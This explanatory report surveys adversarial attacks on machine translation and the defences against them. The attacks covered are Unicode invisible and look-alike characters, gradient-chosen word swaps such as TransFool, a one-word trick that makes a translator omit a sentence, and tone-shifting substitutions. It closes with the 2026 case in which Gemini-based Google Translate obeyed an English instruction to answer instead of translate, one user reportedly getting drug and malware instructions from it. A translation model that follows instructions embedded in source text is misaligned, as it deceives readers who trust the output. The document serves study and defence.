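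The attacker could also try to replace a word in the translation with another. In one example, a misspelling of the German word for "psychotherapist" made the system write "psychopath". This worked best when the replacement was the system's second choice. For its hundredth choice, the success rate was less than a tenth as high. One success at that rank required mangling "Wettbewerb" ("competition") beyond recognition, so it's doubtful that the attack kept the meaning.

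### How one letter changes the tokens

Most translation systems, like Nematus, work with pieces of words. They often choose the pieces by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the pair that occurs most often in a large body of text. The tokeniser, the software that cuts up the text, records these joins and applies them in the same order to any new word.

Suppose the list contains four joins: e + r, a + t, w + at, and wat + er. The word "water" then goes through these stages:

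w a t e r → w a t er → w at er → wat er → water

It ends up as a single token, which the model has seen in thousands of sentences. If someone types "wtaer", only the first join applies:

w t a e r → w t a er

The model now receives four tokens. In its training data, they appeared mostly in other words and rarely or never in this order, so it has to infer from the rest of the sentence that they mean "water".

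Broken multi-letter tokens can't fully explain the failures, because char2char has no such tokens and still failed. A model trained only on clean spelling also learns to rely on exact sequences of letters.

### The same sentence on the screen

A reader would notice a misspelling such as "wtaer", but some changes alter the text that the model receives without altering what appears on the screen. Computers store text as numbers, and the Unicode standard assigns a number to each of more than 140,000 characters. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look the same but have different numbers, and some other characters are invisible.

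In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) changed text in four ways. They inserted invisible characters, replaced letters with look-alikes, and added control characters that make text appear in a different order from how it is stored. They also inserted extra letters, each followed by a backspace that hides it.

In the example above, an invisible character after the "t" in "water" blocks the last join and leaves "wat", the invisible character and "er". A Cyrillic "а" blocks every join except the first. If the model's vocabulary doesn't contain the new character, the tokeniser replaces it with an "unknown" token.

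The researchers needed only the outputs of the models they attacked. For each sentence, their search kept 32 candidate sets of edits, combined them to make new ones, and retained any that moved the translation further from the original translation. They measured this distance as the number of single-character changes needed to turn one translation into the other. Against an English-French model published by Facebook, an attack took about seven minutes per sentence.

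In one example, the model translated "And I think about my father" perfectly, with a BLEU score of 100. One invisible character inside "about" lowered the score to 19.3, and the French now meant, roughly, that it was the end of the road for the father. With two invisible characters, one of which split "father" into "fat" and "her", the translation referred to fatty tissue and scored 12.4. With five, the output was mostly the word "Et" repeated dozens of times.

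The search may have produced the repetition partly because it favoured output that differed greatly from the original, as a long string of repeated words does. The version with one invisible character is more worrying because its French is fluent, so a reader who sees only the translation has no reason to doubt it.

Boucher and colleagues also attacked Google Translate and Microsoft's Azure service, with 20 sentences for each. Sentences designed to attack one service also worsened the other's translations, though the sample was small. When "paypal" contained a single Cyrillic letter, Google Translate produced the Russian word for "dad". An earlier attack in *Fall of Giants* (2021) used invisible characters and, according to *Invisible Threats* (2023), caused errors in Google Translate.

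Changing the order of characters can deceive people even when the translator makes no mistake. In one example, the screen shows a request to send money to account 1234, but the stored digits are 4321. The system correctly translates the stored text into French, giving the account as 4321, so a better translation model would not prevent this attack.

The attacker in these cases is usually someone who writes or passes on the text. Boucher and colleagues give the example of a government that incites violence in a language that a social media company's moderators can't read. If the moderators depend on machine translation, invisible characters could keep them from understanding the posts. The backspace attack is harder to use because most programs leave out deleted characters when someone copies the text.

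### Newer translators

The systems that failed in 2017 were small by current standards. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) compared conventional translators from the OPUS project, each trained on a single language pair, with three larger models. NLLB has 3.3 billion parameters and translates between 202 languages. TowerInstruct is a 7-billion-parameter language model tuned for translation, and GPT-3.5 is a general commercial language model.

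They added errors to between 10% and 100% of the words and scored the translations with COMET, a trained model that compares a translation with the source and a reference. They then fitted a straight line to the scores to estimate how many points each translator would lose if every word contained an error. These are the results from English to French:

| Error in every word | OPUS | NLLB | TowerInstruct | GPT-3.5 |
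|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two letters swapped | 71.0 | 21.8 | 18.7 | 4.5 |
| One letter missing | 64.3 | 21.6 | 18.6 | 7.3 |
| One letter doubled | 47.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Neighbouring key | 73.4 | 25.1 | 27.1 | 8.2 |

All four scored between 87.7 and 88.8 on clean text, so an ordinary quality test would not have shown the difference. The developers of the open models had not used any technique designed specifically to make the models robust to such errors.

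Size and training on many languages don't fully explain the improvement. A version of NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters was nearly as robust as the larger one, but M2M, another multilingual translator of about the same size, did almost as badly as OPUS. The tokeniser also explains only part of the improvement. One keyboard error per word raised the average number of tokens per English word from 1.42 to 2.47 in TowerInstruct and from 1.24 to 2.23 in GPT-3.5. Despite these similar increases, TowerInstruct lost three times as many points, so GPT-3.5 must be better at recovering a word from its pieces.

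The improvement also appears in text that people really wrote. Peters and Martins translated social media posts, mostly from Twitter, and hand-corrected versions of them. From English to German, the errors lowered an automatic estimate of translation quality by 6.5 points for OPUS and 1.2 for GPT-3.5.

GPT-3.5 lost an estimated 20.9 points when translating Korean into English with swapped keystrokes, compared with 5.9 for French. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested 18 language models on several tasks with simulated typing errors. Even modest noise could substantially reduce performance, especially on reasoning tasks. The models were more robust in widely used languages written in the Latin script, but larger models were not consistently more robust than smaller ones. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World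 Noisy Data* (2025) tested models with real typing errors from Wikipedia in six languages, and every model performed worse with them.

There is less evidence on translation specifically, but it is more encouraging. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reviews tests of misspelt text, including a 2024 study of translation by Pan and colleagues, and describes GPT-4 as the most robust model and close to human ability. *Lius* (2026) presents a language model tuned to translate into Kupang Malay, a language of eastern Indonesia. The model correctly translated "emudian", a misspelling of the Indonesian word for "then", but the paper gives only a few examples and no scores to support its claim of robustness.

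GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so today's leading models probably handle ordinary typing errors in major languages at least as well. Peters and Martins placed their errors at random, so their results don't show that these models would withstand an attacker. NLLB and GPT-3.5 also kept producing fluent text as the noise increased, which makes the remaining translation errors harder to notice.

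It is also uncertain how well the newer models handle invisible characters. Many can break an unfamiliar character into bytes, the small units in which computers store text, so they no longer need an "unknown" token. But an invisible character still splits the word around it, and a model's tolerance of visible misspellings is only indirect evidence that it will recognise the split word.

### Training on misspelt text

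The most direct defence is to include errors in the training text. Belinkov and Bisk found that this worked mainly for the kind of error in the training text. A French model trained on scrambled words scored 39.7 BLEU on scrambled text but 3.1 on text with keyboard errors. Training on a mixture of scrambled words, keyboard errors and real errors raised the score on text with real errors from 17.4 to 31.8, but lowered the score on clean text from 42.5 to 37.0.

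Ebrahimi and colleagues compared this mixture with adversarial training on edits chosen with the model's own gradient. They used a similar model, and the BLEU scores for French were:

| Training text | Clean text | Real errors | Chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 37.5 | 19.2 | 5.4 |
| Clean replaced by the noise mixture | 34.6 | 30.7 | 7.1 |
| Clean plus chosen edits | 37.2 | 23.7 | 31.9 |
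| Clean plus chosen edits, real errors and scrambled words | 37.8 | 30.3 | 30.0 |

The last model did well on all three tests and scored no worse on clean French, though the same method lowered the score by about one point in Czech. Adversarial training took three times as long as normal training.

The 7.1 for the noise mixture probably exaggerates its weakness, because the researchers added the chosen edits to text that was already noisy. The two scores of about 30 may be too optimistic, because they come from the same fast attack used in training, which makes one edit in every word at once. The researchers didn't test these models against their slower attacks, which recalculate the gradient after each edit.

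Results conflict on whether training on artificial errors prepares a model for real ones. None of Belinkov and Bisk's models trained only on artificial errors did well on real ones. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that training on a mixture of four kinds of artificial noise recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU points lost to real errors, and changed scores on clean text by less than one point. The same method had no clear effect on Reddit posts. The choice of noise may explain some of the disagreement between the two studies. Belinkov and Bisk's artificial errors never left out a letter, but missing letters made up 32% of a small sample of real German errors they examined.

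### Correcting the text first

A spelling corrector can clean up text before it goes into any translation system, including a commercial one that the user can't retrain. Belinkov and Bisk tried this with Google's spell-checker and Google Translate, accepting the first suggestion for every detected error. The score for French with real errors rose from 16.7 to 21.4, still far below the 43.3 for clean text. In Czech, where the checker often listed many possible word forms, correction lowered the score from 12.3 to 11.2.

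Peters and Martins tested two later correctors, a fast conventional spell-checker and a language model trained to correct errors. With at least half the words misspelt, the language model raised the COMET score of the English-French OPUS translator by more than 40 points. The same corrector slightly worsened translations by GPT-3.5, which could already handle most of the errors. Neither corrector lowered scores on clean text by more than half a point.

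On Reddit posts, however, both correctors lowered the scores of all four translators by at least one point. Only about 2% of the English words in the posts were misspelt, so the correctors had little to fix and many chances to change informal words that were already right. With TowerInstruct as the translator, the language-model corrector improved 29.2% of the sentences and made 34.5% worse.

### Removing hidden characters

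Software can delete invisible characters, and Boucher and colleagues recommend this for many uses, but some languages need them. Persian writers use one to stop two letters from joining, and in several Indian scripts they affect the shape of the letters. A system for such languages can instead include these characters in its vocabulary and learn what they do. For reordered text, the software can apply the display rules first, so that the model receives the characters in the order a person reads them.

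Look-alike letters are harder to normalise. A rule that turns every Cyrillic "а" into a Latin one would damage Russian text. A rule that changes only words mixing the two alphabets would repair a "paypal" written with a Cyrillic "а". But the Russian word "сор" ("litter") consists entirely of letters that look Latin, so the software would have to use the surrounding sentence to distinguish it from an English "cop" written in Cyrillic letters.

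Boucher and colleagues tested a more general defence that turns the text into an image and reads it back with optical character recognition (OCR), so the translation system receives only what a person could see. The defence stopped all attacks that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most that used look-alikes. It also lowered the BLEU score on clean text by 6.2%, because the OCR software sometimes misread ordinary words.

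The researchers created these attacks without the defence in place. This matters little for invisible characters, which disappear when the text becomes an image. However, an attacker who knows about the OCR step could search for look-alike characters that the software misreads. The defence also depends on trustworthy OCR software. *Invisible Threats* describes a backdoor that makes an OCR system add invisible characters to its output when an image contains a chosen pattern.

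## Word substitutions chosen to break a translation

Spelling correction does not stop an attacker who swaps one correctly spelt word for another. The attacker needs a word that looks harmless to a reader but still damages the translation. A translation model's vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens, so most such attacks use the model's gradient to narrow the search.

### From words to vectors and back

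An attacker who has a translator's parameters can compute the gradient of the loss for each word's embedding, the vector that stands for the word. Michel, Li and colleagues, in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, use this to rank possible replacements. If w is the vector of the current word and w′ the vector of a candidate, the swap changes the loss by roughly

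(w′ − w) · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient at w. Suppose that vectors have only two numbers, the current word is at (1, 1) and the gradient is (3, −1). A candidate at (1.2, 0.9) scores 0.2 × 3 + (−0.1) × (−1) = 0.7, and one at (0.9, 1.3) scores −0.6, so the attacker tries the first. Ebrahimi and colleagues ranked letters in the same way.

The estimate doesn't account for meaning. In one example, the attack replaced the first word of the French for "Why do this?" with a word meaning "building". When Michel and colleagues allowed only the ten words with the nearest vectors, a method they call kNN, the replacement meant "interrogate". Nearness in a translation model's vector space is a poor guide to meaning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, point out that a word's neighbours may include its opposite.

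### TransFool step by step

Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *TransFool*, built meaning and fluency into the search itself. Their attack minimises

L_adv + α · L_sim + β · L_lm

where α and β set the weight of the last two terms. The first term is the average log-probability that the translator gives to each of the l tokens of the correct translation y:

L_adv = (1/l) · Σ log p(yᵢ | x′, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

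Lowering it makes the correct translation less likely. The second term compares each of the k tokens in the original sentence with the token in the same place in the altered one:

L_sim = (1/k) · Σ (1 − cos(vᵢ, vᵢ′))

An unchanged token adds nothing, so this term favours sentences with few changes. The vectors v come from a separate language model, because its vector space reflects meaning better than the translator's. The third term, L_lm, is high when the language model assigns the altered sentence a low probability, which is a rough sign that the sentence reads badly.

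The search begins with the vectors of the original sentence and moves all of them a small step against the gradient. The new vectors rarely correspond to real words, so the method replaces each one with the most similar token in the vocabulary. After a small step, most positions return to their original word. If the method has already tried the resulting sentence, it continues from the vectors it had before the replacement, so several small steps can add up to a new word. If the sentence is new, the method translates it and computes the translation's BLEU score. The search stops when the score has fallen to 40% of the original, or after 500 rounds.

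The researchers attacked Marian, which has a separate model for each language pair, and mBART50, which covers 50 languages. Both translators are freely available. The test sentences were in English, about 3,000 each for translation into French and German and 2,000 for translation into Chinese. An attack succeeded if the BLEU score fell below half its original value. For comparison, they also ran kNN and an adapted version of Seq2Sick, an older attack that searches in the translator's own vector space.

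| Translator and output language | TransFool | kNN | Seq2Sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marian, French | 69.4% | 36.5% | 27.0% |
| Marian, German | 69.5% | 39.2% | 35.6% |
| Marian, Chinese | 73.8% | 31.1% | 28.8% |
| mBART50, French | 60.7% | 30.8% | 25.5% |
| mBART50, German | 62.9% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| mBART50, Chinese | 57.5% | 27.3% | 24.3% |

Against the French version of Marian, TransFool changed about 14% of the tokens, compared with 19% for kNN. When the researchers replaced the language model's vectors with the translator's own, the success rate stayed about the same, but the edited sentences were less similar to the originals and included phrases like "the country's editions Licensee".

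In one published example, TransFool changed "Oregon" to "Quebec" in a sentence saying that the most eager is Oregon, which is enlisting 5,000 drivers in the country's biggest experiment. Marian then translated the result into French as, roughly, "Quebec, which is part of the country's biggest experiment, has 5,000 drivers." The new place name is correct, since the input now says Quebec. But the translation also contains two errors that the change of place name doesn't explain. It omits that Quebec is the most eager, and it replaces "enlisting" with "has".

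*A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* (Sadrizadeh, Barbier and colleagues, 2023) avoids repeatedly returning to real words. Its attack gives each position in the sentence a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary and feeds the translator blends of word vectors drawn from those probabilities. This makes the problem smooth, much as averaging over bins did in the attacks on robot arms. After optimising the probabilities, the attack draws 100 real sentences from them and keeps the one with the worst translation. It succeeded on 65% to 73% of sentences, depending on the translator and language. It once changed "working group" to "working Players", and the German translation left the group's whole name in English.

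### Making the translator leave out a sentence

An attacker may want a translation that reads well but leaves out part of the original. In *NMT-Obfuscator Attack*, Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) looked for a single word that, placed between two sentences, makes the translation system omit the second. People who rely on the translation then see only the first sentence.

Let x be the first sentence, t the one to hide, ω the added word and y the translation of x alone. The attack searches for

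minimise L(x + ω + t, y) over ω

where L is the translator's loss and + joins the pieces of text. The loss is low when the translator, given all the text, is likely to output only the translation of the first sentence. The search starts from a random word and moves its vector a step against the gradient, which lowers the loss. It then takes the 20 nearest real words and keeps the one that a language model finds most natural in context. An attempt succeeds if the output differs from y by no more than five tokens.

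| Hidden sentence | Marian, French | Marian, German | mBART50, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| "it's all fake" | 92% | 70% | 78% |
| "I planted the bomb" | 94% | 71% | 78% |
| "the secret code is HX532" | 53% | 45% | 64% |
| "the revolution will begin at 6pm" | 81% | 50% | 76% |
| A password and a request not to share it | 58% | 14% | 58% |

The first sentence of a published example reports that the website of the NSA, an American intelligence agency, had been down for hours. The second begins with an added conjunction and gives a password. Marian's French translation omits the second sentence. The researchers also show one case involving DeepL, a commercial translator, but give no success rate for it.

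The five-token limit is generous for the shortest hidden sentences. A French version of "it's all fake" is only about five tokens long, so an output that included it might still count as a success. This was probably uncommon, since the successful outputs had an average BLEU score of about 96 against y. A bigger problem is that there was no test with a random word or with no added word. A translator trained mostly on single sentences might sometimes stop after the first one anyway, so the table doesn't show how much the chosen word adds.

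The closest earlier attack, the "suffix-dropper" of Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), added a snippet of text that was usually incomprehensible. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues adapted it to their test, it succeeded about as often as their own method, but the language model scored its text as much less natural. Making the added word inconspicuous therefore barely affected the success rate. Splitting the text at full stops and translating each sentence separately should defeat the attack in the NSA example, though an attacker could try joining the two parts with a comma. Software could also flag a translation that is suspiciously short for its source.

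### Changing the tone of a translation

In *Sentiment Perception Adversarial Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems*, Raina and Gales (2023) tried to make a translation sound more positive or negative without changing the tone of the source text. For example, a seller might want a product review to sound more positive in translation than in the original.

The attack needs only the translator's outputs. Write F for the translator and φ for a classifier that estimates how positive a text sounds. The attacker deletes each word xₜ in turn, translates what remains and measures the effect:

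S(xₜ) = |φ(F(x without xₜ)) − φ(F(x))|

The attack then replaces the words with the largest effect, using only synonyms from a dictionary. The new sentence must not be too improbable under a language model, and a second classifier must assign it the same tone as the original.

Raina and Gales tested the attack on leading systems from a 2019 translation competition, with 2,000 sentences per language pair. The attack raised the share of translations with the chosen tone by more than 30% from German to English and by less than 20% from Russian to English (both apparently in percentage points). In a football report, replacing four German words removed "unluckily" from the English translation of a sentence about an own goal, and the classifier's estimated probability that the sentence was positive rose from 8% to 61%.

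Volunteers asked to tell altered sentences from authentic ones did no better than chance, with 49% to 54% correct. This isn't strong evidence that the changes are hard to notice, because the volunteers also received English machine translations of the German and Russian sentences, which suggests that they didn't know those languages well. The altered football report has an article of the wrong gender, an error that a German reader would see at once. The published Russian example has a similar error. It also replaces the Russian for "to NATO" with a phrase meaning "for the good of NATO". In the English output, Skopje will then "benefit NATO", which sounds more positive and is a fair translation of the altered Russian.

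### Attacking a translator through a copy

Most of these attacks need the translator's parameters, which commercial services keep private. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace and colleagues get around this with an imitation attack. The attacker sends a service many sentences and trains their own translator on the sentences and their translations. The attacker then uses this copy's gradients to find adversarial inputs and tries them on the original. The paper's attacks include snippets that cause mistranslations when added to any sentence, and nonsense that the translator turns into malicious text.

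A provider can make copying harder by limiting queries or by altering its translations so that they make poor training material. But ordinary users also receive the altered translations, so altering them lowers their quality somewhat for everyone.

An attacker may not need a copy of the target model. In a black-box test, Sadrizadeh and colleagues computed TransFool's gradients on Marian and queried mBART50 only for translations, which they used to decide when to stop. From English to French, 70.2% of the attacks succeeded, with an average of 27 queries per sentence. WSLS, a black-box search by Zhang and colleagues that uses no gradient, succeeded in 56.2% of cases and needed 1,423 queries. TransFool also succeeded on 67.8% of sentences against Google Translate in French. Attacks built with the French version of Marian succeeded 67.4% of the time against Google Translate in German.

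Sadrizadeh and colleagues take the transfer between languages as a sign that different translators share weaknesses. A less alarming explanation is that the edits change what the sentence means. Every competent translator would then change its output, in every language, and BLEU would fall each time because the reference still translates the original sentence.

### When is a changed translation a mistake?

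A few edits to the source can halve a BLEU score even when the translator makes no errors. Suppose a translation of 27 words matches its reference perfectly. An attacker replaces five well-separated words in the source, and the translator renders each new word correctly. The output now shares 22 of 27 single words with the old reference, 16 of 26 pairs, 10 of 25 triples and 4 of 24 four-word sequences. The score falls from 100 to about 43, so the attack counts as a success despite the correct translation.

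In some published examples, the system appears to translate the altered sentence correctly. In one sentence, TransFool changed "devices" to "vehicles", "controversial" to "unjustified", "state" to "city" and "outdated" to "clearer". Marian's German translation reproduces all four changes and makes no obvious new mistake. In another, TransFool changed a room number and a fax number, and mBART50 correctly copied the new numbers into the Chinese translation.

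A test that compares translations with the original sentence's reference translation can also miss a successful attack. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 case in which Google Translate gave the same Chinese translation for a sentence saying that Biden had won the election and one saying that he had lost. The second translation is badly wrong, but the test finds no attack because the translation still matches the reference for the first sentence.

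Michel and colleagues proposed that an adversarial input should damage the translation more than it changes the source. Write s_src for the similarity of the original and altered source sentences, from 0 to 1. Write s for the similarity of the original translation to the reference and s′ for that of the new translation. The relative damage is

d = (s − s′) / s

or zero if the translation improves. The attack passes if s_src + d is greater than 1, which is the same as saying that d exceeds 1 − s_src, the loss of similarity in the source.

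In one of their examples, three misspelt words in a French sentence reduced the English translation to little more than "de plus". The source similarity was 0.81 and the damage 0.84, so the sum is 1.65 and the attack passes easily. On average, the results were much closer to the line. These are for a French-English translator that works with pieces of words, after three substitutions per sentence:

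| Permitted replacement | Source similarity | Damage to translation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any token | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| One of the ten nearest tokens | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| Same token with letters swapped | 0.88 | 0.18 | 1.06 |

Only the misspellings passed on average in every setting. Both columns use chrF, which compares short runs of characters instead of words, so it somewhat favours swapped letters over new words. Michel and colleagues chose it because it agreed better with human ratings of similarity than BLEU did, with a correlation of 0.59 against 0.42 for French and 0.50 against 0.36 for English. TransFool appears less effective by this measure, since against Marian in French it lowered BLEU by an average of 57% but chrF by only 23%.

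The criterion can also pass an attack that didn't make the translation wrong. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an edit changed a Chinese sentence about the benefits of high technology into one about high-level leadership. The English output changed to match, but its BLEU score against the old reference fell from 39.2 to 2.9, a relative damage of 0.93. Adding the BLEU similarity of the two Chinese sentences, 0.61, gives 1.54, nearly as high as the sum for the ruined French sentence.

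### Translating there and back

Zhang and colleagues therefore do without the old reference. They translate a sentence into the other language with the translator under attack, f, and back again with a second translator, g. The attack's effect is

E = S(x, g(f(x))) − S(x′, g(f(x′)))

where S is the BLEU similarity of two sentences. Each sentence is compared only with its own reconstruction, so an edit that changes the meaning isn't a problem as long as the meaning survives the round trip.

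For example, x could be "Biden just won the election" and x′ the same sentence with "lost". If f gives both the same Chinese translation and g is accurate, the first sentence comes back unchanged and scores 100. The second comes back with "won" in place of "lost" and scores 0, because every three-word sequence in it contains the wrong word. E is therefore 100, its largest possible value, and the test catches an error that comparison with the old reference missed.

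Lai, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation*, object that a bad reconstruction may come from an error in g. In their example, an edit changes the Chinese for "huge" to "light". The translator under attack handles the new sentence well, but g mistranslates the result on the way back. An attacker searching for the largest E will also tend to find such cases, because errors by either translator can raise E.

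To address this, they add a second round trip that starts from the other language. They pass the translation f(x′) through g and then f, and check that the result is close to f(x′). They count an input only if the first round trip does badly and the second does well, which indicates that g can handle the sentence. The rule is cautious because it also discards inputs on which both translators fail, including some where f is at fault.

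Sadrizadeh and colleagues ran a single round trip on TransFool's sentences and scored the results with BLEURT-20, a trained measure of sentence similarity. The original sentences scored 0.81 and the altered ones 0.73. TransFool therefore makes translations worse, but this average loss of about a tenth is far smaller than a 69% success rate suggests. The comparison is rough because the two measures have different scales.

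Their survey of human readers is better evidence that some of the damage is real. For the successful attacks, people rated how well the French output translated the altered English sentence. They gave it lower marks than the reference, even though the reference translated the unaltered sentence. The survey covered only 90 sentences, with two raters each, and the raters agreed only moderately about the references. In a separate survey, TransFool's sentences scored 67.8 out of 100 for similarity to the originals, which the rating guide describes as roughly equivalent with some different details.

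### How well translators hold up

*Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks* (2023) argues, by contrast, that translators are fairly robust, because their output changes roughly in proportion to the change in the input. This fits well with the averages from Michel and colleagues, where replacing three tokens with near neighbours reduced similarity by 23% in the source and 19% in the translation. If translators were as fragile as image classifiers, a small change to the source would cause a much larger one in the output.

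In TransFool's results, the original and altered English sentences had a BLEURT-20 similarity of 0.66, while their French translations had a similarity of 0.49. The translations changed more than the English sentences did, but not drastically more.

Both findings can be true, because an average is a poor guide to the worst cases. An ordinary substitution usually produces an ordinary change in the translation. But the Oregon sentence lost a clause, and in another of TransFool's examples a mangled place name made mBART50 omit a whole sentence about a man in a wingsuit. An attacker who can choose the sentence needs only one such case, but spoiling the translation of a particular document without changing the document's own meaning is harder than the published success rates imply.

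All these experiments used conventional translators. There appears to be no published test of gradient-chosen word substitutions on a current LLM-based translator. LLM-based translators tolerate typing errors, but that doesn't show whether they would withstand these substitutions, because translating an unusual sentence of correctly spelt words is a different task from recovering a damaged sentence.

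### Training on altered sentences

Cheng, Jiang and Macherey applied adversarial training to word substitutions in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs* (2019). Their method picks random words in a sentence, uses a language model to generate plausible replacements, and chooses the one whose vector lies closest to the direction of the gradient. Using the language model to limit the candidates excludes many of the absurd substitutions that the gradient alone would select.

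The choice of substitutions matters because the altered sentence normally keeps its old translation. Michel and colleagues trained with the loss

(1 − α) · L(x, y) + α · L(x′, y)

where x′ is the altered source, y is the unchanged translation and α sets the balance between them. If x′ no longer means what y says, the second term teaches the system to mistranslate. They compared substitutions of any word with swapped letters that leave the word recognisable, using a small French-English translator:

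| Training | Score on clean text (chrF) | Loss under swapped-letter attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.7 | 23.6% |
| Any-word substitutions only | 53.4 | 25.7% |
| Swapped letters only | 55.6 | 15.7% |
| Original text and any-word substitutions | 55.6 | 24.9% |
| Original text and swapped letters | 55.9 | 16.1% |

Training on swapped letters reduced the damage from a letter-swapping attack by about a third and had almost no effect on the score for clean text. Training only on any-word substitutions lowered the clean score by more than two points, and neither version that included such substitutions protected against the attack. The attack used only swapped letters, which the successful models had trained on, so these results don't show that the same training would stop TransFool.

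Lai and colleagues address the mismatch by changing both the source text and its translation. They replace a source phrase with the candidate that does the most damage in round-trip translation, then have another model fill in a matching phrase on the target side. The new pair should still be a correct translation, even if its meaning differs from the original pair's. They report better results on both artificial and natural errors, and good performance on clean text. The method depends on the second model choosing the right phrase, because a wrong choice would again train the translator on a mismatched pair.

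## Google Translate answering questions instead of translating them

A translator built on a large language model can also fail by doing something other than translating, as Google Translate users discovered in February 2026. Google had moved the service to its Gemini language models in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*. A new "Advanced" mode was meant to give more natural translations, and users could still switch to the older "Classic" mode.

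A Tumblr user called Argumate typed a question in Chinese and, on the next line, an English instruction to put the answer in the translation. Google Translate should have translated the question and left the instruction unchanged, but it sometimes replaced the instruction with an answer. When the question was whether it thought it was conscious, the answer was "(Yes)".

### What users could reproduce

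*Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to replicate Argumate's examples on 7 February, using a desktop computer connected through Chicago. All of them worked except a question about Google's founders, which the system refused to answer. The system answered the question about consciousness roughly 50% of the time, but the post doesn't give the number of attempts.

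The tester then varied the input. The trick worked with questions in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic and French, and with or without brackets around the instruction. It failed when the translation was from English, when the instruction was in French, German or Japanese, or when the question and instruction were on the same line. In every successful test, both the instruction and the output were in English, so the results don't show which of the two mattered. Translating from Chinese into French, once with an English instruction and once with a French one, would help show which did.

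The trick also stopped working when the tester reworded the instruction, and the tester suggested that the original wording might resemble instructions used in the model's training. But other wordings worked for other people. Phonandroid's *Google Traduction se met curieusement à discuter avec les utilisateurs* describes a screenshot, posted on X on 6 February, that shows a different wording. One LessWrong commenter used another to make the system expand the start of a sentence into a short story.

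Several commenters could not reproduce the effect, and one could do so only with automatic language detection on. Another got an answer in desktop Firefox, but not when the browser identified itself as a phone. hi-tech.ua's *Google Translate has a chatbot mode powered by artificial intelligence* mentions reports that an American IP address made a difference. The most likely explanation is that Google was serving different translators to different users.

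On 9 February, Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reported that the behaviour appeared only in Advanced mode and that Google had not commented. Google does not seem to have commented or announced a fix since then. A failed attempt today would be weak evidence that Google has fixed the problem, because the trick never worked for some users.

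In these tests, the person who typed the instruction also read the output, so nobody was deceived. The Decoder reports that another user got the service to produce instructions for making drugs and malware. That is a failure of Google's safeguards, but the user was the attacker there too. Readers would be at greater risk if someone hid an instruction in a web page, because visitors who can't read the original would have no way to notice. The LessWrong tester did not try web pages, documents or the API, so it is unknown whether the trick worked there.

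### Why the instruction gets through

A translator has to understand an instruction to translate it. To put "close the door" into German, it must recognise a command and choose between verb forms for a friend, several friends or a stranger. A general language model can use the same understanding to carry out some instructions, such as answering a question.

The model's tendency to treat the text only as material to translate should prevent it from answering questions in the text. But the text and the instruction to translate reach the model in the same sequence of tokens. The software can label the text or put it in quotation marks, but the labels and marks are also tokens, and only training determines how the model responds to them. Robots that follow instructions on printed signs have the same weakness.

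The 50% success rate could come from a language model choosing its words at random. A faithful translation and an answer both begin with the question in English and an opening bracket, so they first differ at the next token. If the model gives a probability of 0.5 to the first word of the instruction and 0.5 to "Yes", and samples from these probabilities, the same input will produce a copy of the instruction half the time and an answer the other half. However, a user would see much the same thing if Google sent half the requests to a different model.

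### Guesses about the model behind the service

The tests show that at least one version of the service could follow instructions in the text it was translating. They are much weaker evidence of which model it was. When asked, it described itself as a large language model trained by Google and, according to The Decoder, as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but a model's description of itself is unreliable. LessWrong commenters noticed that it gave the year as 2024, and they suggested various small Google models it might be. One commenter warned that a small model trained on a larger one's output might pick up the larger model's answers about itself.

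The LessWrong post also argues that a model claims to be conscious by default and denies it only after being trained as a chat assistant. The system's other answers make this hard to believe. It said it was happy and also that it was sad, that it worked as a teacher, and that its hair was "[insert hair color here]". As one commenter pointed out, these look like examples of what someone might reply. They are poor evidence about the model's view of itself, and even poorer evidence that it is conscious.

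The model followed instructions, so the tests also do not support the suggestion in the post's title that users had reached a "base model", meaning one not yet trained to follow instructions.

### Early experiments with 817 questions

Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024) had demonstrated the same weakness two years earlier in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection Attacks*. They translated 817 English questions from a test of truthfulness into German, French, Romanian and Russian. Before each question, they added a sentence telling the system to answer it instead of translating it. They tested six families of models: GPT-3, InstructGPT, T5, FLAN-T5, Llama 2 and Llama 2-chat.

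BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality, did not help detect answers. In one case, the reference translation was "What are some movies still banned in Australia for being offensive?" A correct translation that used "films" and "offensiveness" scored 23. The statement "No movies are banned in Australia for being offensive" answers the question instead of translating it, but it scored 39 because it repeats the last six words of the reference.

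The published scores don't quite match the BLEU formula given earlier. With punctuation marks counted as words and the usual penalty for short outputs, the formula gives about 44 for the translation and 45 for the answer. The answer still scores higher, but the published gap almost disappears.

Sun and Miceli-Barone therefore counted how many outputs ended with a question mark, as every correct translation should. This measure is also imperfect, because without an example translation in the prompt, Llama 2 often copied English questions unchanged, and each copy counted as a success.

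### When larger models did worse

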